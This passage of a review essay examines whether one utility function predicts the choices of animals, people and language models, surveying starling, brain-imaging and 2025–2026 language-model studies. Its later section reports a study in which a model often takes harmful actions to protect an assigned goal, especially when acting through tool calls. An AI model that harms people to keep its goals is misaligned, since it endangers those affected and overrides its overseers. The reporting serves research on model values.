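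No function of food and delay alone can explain the preference for C over B. If those are the only inputs, the result rules out both fixed weights and one ordering plus noise. If the keys themselves may be inputs, one ordering plus noise fits rather well, with the birds liking A best, then C, then B, but not always acting on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the context in which they ran a choice made no significant difference to the birds' preferences, so the birds' values depended on where they had learned about a key rather than where they chose.

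*Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews a 2005 experiment in which starlings learned about one key while hungry and another after a meal. The birds later preferred the key they had learned about while hungry, whether they were hungry or well fed when choosing. Fish and grasshoppers have shown similar preferences. In some of the starling experiments, the birds even preferred an option with a longer wait for the same food because they had learned about it while hungry.

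This supports shard theory's claim that reward builds a value that reflects the circumstances of learning and persists when those circumstances no longer apply. But shard theory also predicts that a value's influence varies with the present situation, and in these tests a bird's present hunger made no difference to which key it preferred. Kacelnik and colleagues suggest that such learning usually serves animals well in the wild, where a food that an animal tends to find when starving is worth more to it.

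Changes in an animal's state, such as its hunger, can also make consistent preferences look inconsistent. People can read a description of a new option, but animals have to try it, which may leave them better or worse fed than before. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, showed that a decoy could change starlings' choices by changing how well fed they were. Such a bird may have the same objective throughout, like the agent whose exchange rate depended on how many apples it already had, so some reports of the attraction effect in animals may not count against a single objective.

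### Self-control and a common currency in the brain

Brain activity might show whether an agent puts its values on a single scale before it acts, which choices can't show. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) scanned dieters while they chose what to eat, focusing on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is more active the more a person wants an option. This activity reflected both taste and health in dieters who often resisted tasty but unhealthy food, but only taste in the others. A second region, the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active when people successfully controlled themselves, and Hare and colleagues concluded that it helps bring health into the calculation.

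Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the study with 80 people, who rated 50 foods for health and taste and then chose which to eat. They confirmed the finding about taste and health but found no strong support for the role of the second region. Only 6 of the 80 people met the original definition of a successful self-controller, so the researchers relaxed it, but only 15 met the looser definition.

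Both studies compare one group of people with another. The same difference would appear if some dieters always gave health a high weight and others always gave it none, so the finding about taste and health doesn't rule out any of the five models. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* is more informative because it concerns changes in a person's goals. It found that different goals for controlling one's diet changed how both regions responded to food, and that in some cases the effects faded once people stopped concentrating on the goal. This is hard to reconcile with fixed weights, though a single objective could still explain it if people wanted to follow the goal for as long as it was in force.

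Many neuroscientists expected to find a common scale because economic models assume one. *Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that internally consistent choices require a common currency for comparing options, so researchers looked for one in the brain. A good deal of evidence seems to fit this idea. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review that questions it, describes a study in which activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people would trade money for a look at an attractive face. In monkeys choosing between juices, some orbitofrontal neurons respond to the value of a particular juice on offer and others to the value of the juice the monkey chooses. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* adds that electrical stimulation of the area can bias or disrupt such choices.

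Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that brains don't by default choose by representing value on a common scale, and that people and animals could instead learn directly what to do in each situation. Neural activity that rises with value wouldn't refute this, since it might accompany a choice without causing it. Experiments that interfere with the brain are a better test, but their results conflict. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect, while *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that studies which damaged or silenced the orbitofrontal cortex have disagreed about the effect on choice.

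Even a clear answer would not rule out most of the five models. The gating formula also puts an agent's values on one scale each time it chooses, so a common currency at the moment of choice is compatible with values that conflict from one context to the next. An agent with no such currency might still choose as if it had a utility function. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worms choose between foods as if they were maximising utility, and points out that consistent choices don't require reasoning.

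## Whether one utility function predicts a language model's choices

Language models, AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, are in some ways easier to test than people or starlings. An experimenter can ask a model the same question twenty times, and it won't get tired or hungry or remember its last answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used repeated questioning in *Utility Engineering* to test whether a single utility function could predict a model's choices between hundreds of outcomes. They concluded that it could, and that such a function fit the choices of more capable models better. Four studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt parts of that conclusion.

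### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. If the model picked the kayak over a coffee mug 16 times, they recorded an 80% preference for the kayak. In this kind of study, "prefer" means only that the model picks one option more often than the other. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked only about the roughly 9,000 likely to be most informative.

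They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a type of model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927. It treats an outcome's utility as something that varies from one choice to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of picking x over y is then

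P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the kayak has a mean of 1, the mug has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model picks the kayak 76% of the time. If the mug's standard deviation is 3 instead, the figure drops to 62%. The means put all 500 outcomes in a single order, so this is a version of one ordering plus noise.

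The researchers measured how decisive each model's answers were, which they took as a sign of complete preferences, and how often preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle. They also checked how well the fitted utilities predicted a model's majority answer on pairs left out of the fitting. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, favoured one side of a pair by 90.3% on average, and the utilities predicted 92.0% of its preferences. For a simulated chooser that answered at random, the figures were 58.7% and 50.3%. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of trios formed a cycle.

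More capable models valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models also named the option with the highest fitted utility more often.

These results show that the models don't answer at random, and a fixed ordering predicts most of the larger models' choices. But nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of question, much as the budget experiment with Dutch adults tested consistency in one setting. Some findings also suggest that the function might not carry over to other settings. Mazeika and colleagues report that models deny ranking one group's lives above another's when asked directly, although their forced choices imply exchange rates that value one group's lives more.

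They also found that larger models discount future rewards along a curve closer to a hyperbola than to the exponential curve a constant discount rate produces. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, like the average of two shareholders' discount functions. A model that restarted the curve each day would therefore abandon its own plans, even if the curve fitted its answers well on any one day.

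### What a pooled fit recovers

Pooling the 20 answers to each question keeps the effect of order out of the utilities, but it can also hide the influence of context. Suppose a model always picks whichever outcome comes first. It will pick each outcome ten times out of 20, so it will look indifferent between them in the fit, even though the order decided every answer.

In preference learning, developers fit a utility function to people's comparisons and then train an AI system to score highly on it. In 2024, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out what this fit recovers when it omits a context that affects choices, such as which person gave each answer. Their theorem concerns the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking each of two options is proportional to exp(U), where U is the option's utility. If every pair comes up equally often, the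 fitted utilities rank the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against each of the others.

The best-fitting utilities make each option's predicted total of wins against all opponents equal its actual total. An option with a higher utility has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. Ranking the options by utility therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

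This can be misleading. Suppose the adviser has 60% of its conversations at the office and 40% at the bedside, but the records don't show where each one took place. It chooses among the blunt answer X, the gentle answer Y, and Z, a worse gentle answer that scores 3 for candour and 8 for kindness.

| Pair | Choice at the office | Choice at the bedside | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | X | Y | X 60%, Y 40% |
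| X or Z | X | Z | X 60%, Z 40% |
| Y or Z | Y | Y | Y 100% |

X wins 60% of its comparisons on average, Y wins 70%, and Z wins 20%. The fitted function therefore ranks Y above X and predicts that the adviser will pick X over Y about 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Its ranking of Y, X, Z is also wrong for both rooms, since the adviser ranks X first at the office and last at the bedside. If the experimenter had left out Z, the function would have ranked X above Y.

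The theorem doesn't apply exactly to the fit in *Utility Engineering*, which uses a different formula and doesn't sample all pairs equally. The fit's high accuracy also limits how often a hidden context could have reversed the models' choices, but only for contexts that varied during the experiment, such as the order of the options.

### Making an option better

A utility function that describes a model's values should predict its choices when an option improves. Suppose a model picks a working generator over a kayak, and an excellent generator over a working one. It should then pick the excellent generator over the kayak. If it picks the kayak, its choices form a cycle, like the pizza preferences in Yudkowsky's money pump.

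Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with "ladders" of seven statements. For each ladder, they took an outcome from the *Utility Engineering* set and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions, changing only one property from rung to rung. Human checkers reviewed the ladders, and the researchers then kept the 100 that passed several further checks. One check was whether another model, GPT-5.5, put all seven rungs in the intended order.

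They then compared every rung with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model picked each of the seven rungs over one outcome. A curve passed only if it never fell from one rung to the next. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% passed. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Most of the drops therefore don't come from the models misjudging which rung is better.

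Most models had fewer reversals when they could reason, meaning that they wrote out their thinking before answering.

| Model | Curves without a reversal, reasoning off | Curves without a reversal, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

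The conflict with *Utility Engineering* is smaller than these figures suggest. If a model's choices match a utility function 92% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all seven choices on a ladder match is 0.92⁷, or about 56%. This comparison is rough because not every error causes a reversal, but it shows that a function can predict most choices and still fail on many ladders. Ajayi and colleagues found that a statement's position on its ladder helped predict new choices on about 95% of ladders. The models mostly respond in the right direction to an improvement, but not at every step.

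The pass rate is also an imperfect measure of coherence. A model that rejects all seven rungs has a flat curve, which passes even though it doesn't show that the model responds to improvements. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves passed, but only 58.0% showed a statistically significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. A model whose choices change more from rung to rung also has more chances to fail. GPT-5.4 Nano, with reasoning off, had a significant trend in 86.1% of its curves but the lowest pass rate in the table.

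Some reversals could come from preferential gaps. If Thornley's agent had to choose between the Fabergé egg and its wedding album, it might pick the egg, and later pick the album over the egg plus a dollar, without contradicting any preference. A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" makes such an agent look incoherent. If the agent happened to answer the same way each time, its preferences could instead look complete.

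Ajayi and colleagues suggest that each comparison may bring out a different response to how the statements are framed. The model's choices would then depend on context, with each pair of statements serving as its own context. They also found fewer reversals on life and species than on religion and personal freedom, which they attribute to more disagreement about the latter two in the training text. However, they had only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so this pattern may not be reliable.

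### One noisy ordering or several

Cycles can also arise if a model has several consistent orderings and doesn't always follow the same one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven models with publicly available weights. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs, using four versions of the instructions and presenting each pair in both orders.

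The first test for a single ordering relies on strong stochastic transitivity. Under this property, if a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Choices that follow a single ordering always have this property if the noise is independent and equally spread for every option.

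Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model's choices departed from what a single ordering would predict, then compared the result with 1,000 simulations of a single ordering with noise. In nearly every combination of model and task, the gap was too large to attribute to chance. It persisted when they analyzed each version of the instructions and each presentation order separately, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain it.

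They took this to rule out all random utility models, including Thurstone's. But Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own standard deviation, and a Thurstonian model of that kind need not satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. A and B might be two sums of money, and C a pet parrot whose appeal varies wildly from one choice to the next. The formula gives

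P(A over B) = Φ(1 / √0.02) ≈ 1.00,

P(B over C) = Φ(1 / √100.01) ≈ 0.54,

P(A over C) = Φ(2 / √100.01) ≈ 0.58.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be almost 1. The model violates this condition badly, even though it has a single ordering and independent noise. A violation therefore rules out a single ordering with equally spread noise, but not the model in *Utility Engineering*.

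A cycle of majorities would be stronger evidence. In a Thurstonian model with independent noise, A beats B more than half the time only if A has the higher mean. Whatever the standard deviations, this rules out a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. If this isn't a sampling accident, no Thurstonian fit with independent noise can reproduce it. But the totals they report measure shortfalls from strong stochastic transitivity, so they don't show how common such cycles are.

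### What the mixtures mean

Having rejected a single ordering, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture. Before each choice, the model in effect draws one of up to five orderings at random and then follows it with some noise. If πₖ is the probability of drawing ordering k, then

P(x over y) = π₁ × P₁(x over y) + π₂ × P₂(x over y) + … + π₅ × P₅(x over y).

Each Pₖ is a Bradley–Terry probability combined with some chance of a coin toss. To count the orderings in use, they calculated

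exp(−(π₁ ln π₁ + π₂ ln π₂ + … + π₅ ln π₅)).

This gives 2 if a model draws two orderings equally often, but only 1.38 if it draws one of them 90% of the time.

On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, to 4.89 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The maximum was 5, and this limit may have affected DeepSeek's result. The method also became less accurate at five orderings in tests on simulated data. The effective number for human answers was 2.57, but these came from many individuals, so they don't show that any one person switches between orderings.

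In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But Chawla and colleagues compared it only with Bradley–Terry models, with and without coin tosses. They didn't test a model that gives each item its own standard deviation, as Mazeika and colleagues' does, so the comparison doesn't show that mixtures predict better than that method.

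Gemma 4 31B failed the test for a single ordering on all four tasks, but the mixture method found only one ordering on three of them. Failing the test is therefore not, by itself, evidence of several orderings. Unequal noise or noise that is correlated between items could also cause the failure. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from a mixture.

Mixtures also appeared on factual questions. Four of the seven models had more than two effective orderings for city populations. Denver was third among the 50 cities in two of DeepSeek-R1's orderings, which had a combined probability of 41%, and 41st in its main ordering. Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual mixtures to persistent confusion about particular items and the moral ones to multiple values. They may be right, but the same statistical pattern appears in both, so the fit alone can't show that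 the moral orderings represent values.

The formula Chawla and colleagues used has no term for context, so it describes a random mixture of orderings rather than context-dependent values. But they pooled all the prompts before fitting their mixtures, including some that told the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian, so some of the orderings could belong to particular prompts. Fitting each prompt separately would show whether the probabilities change.

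Strong enough cycles could also distinguish a fixed mixture of orderings from weights that depend on the pair on offer. Any consistent ordering agrees with at most two of the choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under a fixed mixture the percentages for these three choices can't add up to more than 200%. All three could be 60%, but they couldn't all be 90%. Weights that depend on the pair could produce the larger majorities, for example if age counted for more when a dilemma involved a child.

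### Whether the fitted preferences motivate anything

If a fitted utility function describes an objective that a model pursues in general, the model should also work harder for outcomes the function ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving different kinds of animals, and adopting different policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models were coherent by the standard of *Utility Engineering*.

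The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompts presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome went with each.

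Over 8,400 comparisons, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked that the models could do better and that the judges would notice. When they added a plea about how much the competition mattered, the models' pieces won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, but less. When winning would fund something harmful, the models did worse than when the prompt named no outcome, winning 40.5% of the time.

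The models could have produced better work, but offering a preferred outcome didn't lead them to do so. They may not have believed that the sponsor existed. The quality fell when the outcomes were harmful, so the models didn't simply ignore the consequences in the prompt. But training to avoid assisting with harm could have lowered the quality whether or not they believed the offer.

The result doesn't rule out a different single objective. For example, a model might always aim to respond in the way its training rewarded. It would rank outcomes when asked to and write a better essay when asked for more effort, but it would have no reason to work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models grow more alike with scale, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. The fitted function could therefore partly reflect how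 people write about outcomes rather than what the model will work to bring about.

Preferences may still carry over to other kinds of choice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and others, in which models' preferences predicted some of their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the newest models because of the cost, and they note that later models could behave differently.

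### Coherence and scale

*Utility Engineering* compares models of different sizes, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and reports a correlation of about 0.76 between how well a utility function predicts a model's choices and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The study by Ajayi and colleagues, which included several newer models, found no such trend on its ladders. GPT-5.4 Mini had fewer reversals than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, passed on 60.0% of its curves without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

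Both results can be right, because avoiding every reversal on a ladder is a different test from predicting individual choices. Training methods also differ between models of different sizes. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, and Ajayi and colleagues speculate that this makes the small model's values more coherent. The effect of scale is hard to isolate without models that differ only in size.

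Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied scale within a single family of models, though they measured the consistency of errors and not of preferences. They asked models the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error consists of bias, as when it always gives the same wrong answer, and variance, as when its answers vary at random. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of error that comes from variance. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on the MMLU benchmark. On easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

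The share of a model's error that comes from variance can rise even as its answers become more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, so variance makes up 20% of its error. If a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, the share rises to 75%, even though the larger model is more accurate and more consistent. Hägele and colleagues found that bias shrank faster than variance on the hardest questions as models grew.

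Their results on reasoning need not conflict with the ladder study. Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, even across attempts at the same question. But a model may reason for longer on a particular attempt because it has got into difficulty, so the length of an attempt doesn't show what extra reasoning would do in general. When they gave a model a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in most cases. The researchers in the ladder study also changed the reasoning deliberately, by turning it on.

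Error-incoherence also can't reveal the adviser's kind of conflict, because the adviser's answers don't vary within either room. To find such a conflict in a language model, researchers have to change the context while keeping the options the same.

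## How a language model's values change with context

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose between the same pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no writing task. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

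Each prompt named the writing task before the two options and again after them, with an instruction to reason within that task. The model could write a few paragraphs of reasoning before answering "A" or "B". Trhlik and colleagues used writing tasks instead of roles because a role tells a model to answer as somebody else, so its answers would be expected to change. The video script comes close to a role, though, because the model has to write as the user who will deliver it.

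### Stable rankings and shifting exchange rates

In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven regions of the world, sums of money, animals saved, more computing power for AI systems, nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. Every model compared all 1,225 pairs of outcomes 20 times in each context. They then fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each context.

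A model's overall ranking of outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between its rankings in two contexts. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both results can hold because small moves have little effect on a rank correlation. If all 50 outcomes moved four places, the correlation would still be about 0.96, but four places can be enough to change whether a death in one region ranks above or below a death in another.

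The 60.8% figure also makes the instability look more widespread than it is, because it counts every outcome that changes rank in at least one of the ten possible pairs of the five contexts. Across all the individual comparisons between two contexts, 21.9% showed a significant change. The changes were larger for some kinds of outcome than for others.

| Kind of outcome | Average change in rank | Comparisons with a significant change |
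|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human life | 2.9 places | 24% |
| The model's own fate | 2.7 places | 22% |
| Power for AI systems | 2.7 places | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 places | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 places | 7% |

Some of these changes affect choices people would care about. While writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions while writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

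Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between outcomes by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That difference is substantial, though well below the adviser's ninefold shift between the office and the bedside.

An exchange rate, the ratio of two utilities, depends on where the scale has its zero, which choices between outcomes don't determine. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. Suppose that in one context, preventing a death has a utility of 3 and a sum of money has a utility of 1. In another context, the model rates "no change" higher by 0.5 and everything else the same. Resetting "no change" to zero lowers the other two utilities to 2.5 and 0.5, so the exchange rate rises from 3 to 5. But the difference between them is still 2, so the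 model chooses between preventing the death and the money as before.

Utilities close to zero make this worse. If an outcome's utility is 0.02 in one context and 0.2 in another, every exchange rate that involves it changes tenfold, though a difference of 0.18 would hardly affect any choice. This probably inflates the largest shifts. On average, the highest rate was more than 38 times the lowest for one pair of outcomes in twenty, and for the model Mistral Small 4 it was more than 155 times.

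The typical shift is better supported. When Trhlik and colleagues priced outcomes only against $1 million or $100 million, amounts whose value should be well above zero, the highest rate was still about twice the lowest. Comparing the highest of five estimates with the lowest exaggerates the change, since some of the difference is sampling error. The median pair's rate shifted by an average factor of 1.55 between two contexts.

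These results are evidence against fixed weights, a fixed mixture of orderings, and a single ordering with noise. But a single ordering is a good approximation for choices between very different outcomes, such as curing a disease and owing money. The results fit both context-dependent values and a single objective that takes the context as an input.

### Paraphrases and temperature

Trhlik and colleagues ran a separate experiment to check whether the writing task mattered more than incidental features of the prompt. The models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, namely which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model, trait and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the choices differed, and they did in 37% of 300 tests.

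For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, they also paraphrased the prompt and varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

| What changed | Tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5% of such tests would come out significant by chance, so temperature had no detectable effect and paraphrasing had little. This comparison covers only one model's rankings of countries, so it doesn't show how much a paraphrase would change exchange rates between lives and money. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that their fitted utilities were largely stable when they translated or reworded the questions.

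### Changed values or a changed guess

A model might choose differently when writing a Reddit post because its values change, or because it predicts that such a post would contain a different choice. Trhlik and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right, but note that the choices depend on context either way. That is enough for predicting the choices, but the two explanations have different consequences for the aggregate coherence hypothesis. A model whose only aim is to write what the task calls for has a single objective, even though it would choose differently in each context.

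Changed values don't seem to be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to factual questions also differed between contexts. Its answers about which country is more democratic differed in eight of the ten pairs of contexts, more often than its answers about any matter of taste, and its answers about life expectancy differed in six. Which country is more democratic is partly a matter of judgment, but life expectancy doesn't depend on the model's values. The writing task must therefore have affected something besides its values, such as which facts the model recalled or which answers it treated as fitting the text.

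Compared with their own averages, all five models also favoured countries of the Global South more in the video script and countries of the Global North more when they had no writing task. Models from different developers learn from similar text, so they may have learned similar expectations about what video bloggers say. But shard theory could also explain the shared shift, if training on text from different settings builds values that are active in those settings. The result shows that a prompt without a writing task, which earlier studies relied on, isn't free of context.

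Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the model a choice with effects outside the text. Suppose a model is writing a Reddit post and also decides how to split a donation, which it knows the post will never mention. If it splits the donation as it would while writing a news article, its answers in the post probably reflected what it thought the post should say. If the split follows the preferences it expressed in the post, the writing task has changed more than what the model writes. Researchers could then offer the model a way to lock in the split before it moves on to another task, like the seal on the adviser's note.

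### Questionnaires, dilemmas and real conversations

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten language models' general statements about values with their responses to particular cases. It covers ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The models first answered a standard questionnaire that describes people with various values. They then responded to dilemmas that set two values against each other, such as a dam that would give one country power over its neighbours but ruin their environment. Another language model scored how closely each response matched each value, from 1 to 6.

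Relative to the other values, tradition and benevolence scored higher in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for all ten models, by averages of 0.78 and 0.64 points. Conformity scored lower in nine models, by an average of 0.99, and universalism, concern for all people and nature, scored lower in eight, by an average of 0.53. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from broad ideals to more pragmatic priorities.

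This is weaker evidence of shifting weights than it may seem, because the options changed along with the setting. The questionnaire covers one value at a time, while the dilemmas trade each value off against particular others. Universalism, for example, competes only with power and achievement. An agent could endorse equality in a questionnaire and make an exception in a hard case without changing how it weighs equality against the competing value.

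Zhang and colleagues also varied the instructions while keeping the dilemmas the same. A model told to argue for one side expressed that side's value more than it did in its neutral responses, and a model told to argue for the other side expressed it less. This held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. In a further test on two models, telling the model to treat a value as the one supreme principle always moved that value to first place. But a model can follow such an instruction without changing its values, just as a barrister can argue for the prosecution one week and the defence the next with the same objective throughout.

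When the prompt demanded an immediate choice and warned that delay would cause a disaster, security became more important in all ten models and pleasure less important. A fixed objective can account for this, since the warning implies that more is at stake.

When Zhang and colleagues invited the models to criticise a value, all ten still gave a neutral or favourable view of self-direction and universalism on average, but they criticised power, achievement and tradition. So if the models' values depend on context, some weights may vary much less than others.

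In Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 real conversations with Claude and identified 3,307 values that the model expressed. Some, such as transparency, came up in many kinds of conversation. Others were more specialised, such as "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events.

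These results show when the model's values are active, but they are little evidence of how it trades them off. Even an agent with fixed weights would rarely mention historical accuracy when asked about a relationship, because it isn't relevant to most such questions. To find a change in weights, the researchers would have needed conversations that offered the same trade-off in different settings.

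### One conflict in several formats

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) came closer to this by presenting the same conflicts in eight formats. In each conflict, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to either do something harmful to protect a goal it had been given or refuse and lose the goal. The simplest format described the conflict in a few lines and asked for a one-letter answer. The most realistic format gave the model a simulated mailbox, where it had to read messages to find the relevant facts.

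They began by checking whether the model had a consistent way to weigh goals against harms within the simplest format. They asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe, then used the answers to give each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score. These comparisons never set a goal against a harm. They then predicted the model's choices in 252 conflicts with the formula

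margin = α + β₁ × importance − β₂ × severity.

The margin measures how strongly the model favours the harmful action. The model chooses harm half the time at a margin of 0 and about 95% of the time at 3. The formula explained 56% of the variation in margins for conflicts it had not been fitted to, and almost as much when the conflict involved a new goal or harm. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm it was paired with raised the 56% only to 59%. Within this one format, a single exchange rate between importance and severity describes a good part of the model's behaviour.

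Jaipersaud and Creager then placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios, still with a one-letter answer. The new margins were roughly

−7.53 + 1.10 × (old margin).

A conflict with an old margin of 3 would have a new one of about −4.2, so the chance of a harmful choice would fall from 95% to between 1% and 2%. This large change looks more like a penalty added to every harmful action than a new exchange rate between importance and severity. A penalty alone would leave the conflicts in the same order, but the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69, so some conflicts changed places, perhaps partly because of details in the stories.

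The next table shows how often the model chose harm in the same 94 conflicts as the format became more realistic.

| Format | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Scenario, one-letter answer | 37.5% |
| Scenario, answer in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Scenario, answer by calling a software tool | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the harmful option pointed out | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with the relevant messages open | 25.4% |
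| Mailbox, with the messages still to be found | 2.8% |

In 84% of the runs in the last row, the model never resolved the conflict either way, so the low figure doesn't mean that it usually refused. Among the runs that did reach a resolution, about one in six was harmful. Someone who inferred the model's values from the 2.8% alone would conclude that it was averse to harm, when it had usually failed to find the facts.

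The difference between answering in a sentence and calling a tool is more informative, because the scenario stayed the same. Among responses that resolved the conflict, the harmful share rose from 52% to 85%. The change in answer format seems to give the model no new information, which favours context-dependent values over the other models. A defender of the single objective could reply that the model learned from the list of tools which actions were possible. Showing the same list before both kinds of answer would test this.

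In another experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager had the model give a one-letter answer, then asked it to act by calling a tool. Sometimes they inserted the letter themselves, whether or not the model would have chosen it. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after an inserted harmful answer, and about 3% of the time after an inserted refusal. The effect was nearly as strong when the model had strongly favoured the other answer, so its action depended mostly on what it appeared to have chosen already. We might expect an agent with a settled objective to reverse a choice it disfavours more often, unless it treats the recorded choice as a commitment or an instruction.

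All of this comes from one model, and it may not hold for others.

### Looking inside the network

When a model chooses differently in two contexts, its behaviour alone may not show whether it uses one set of internal values or several. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input.

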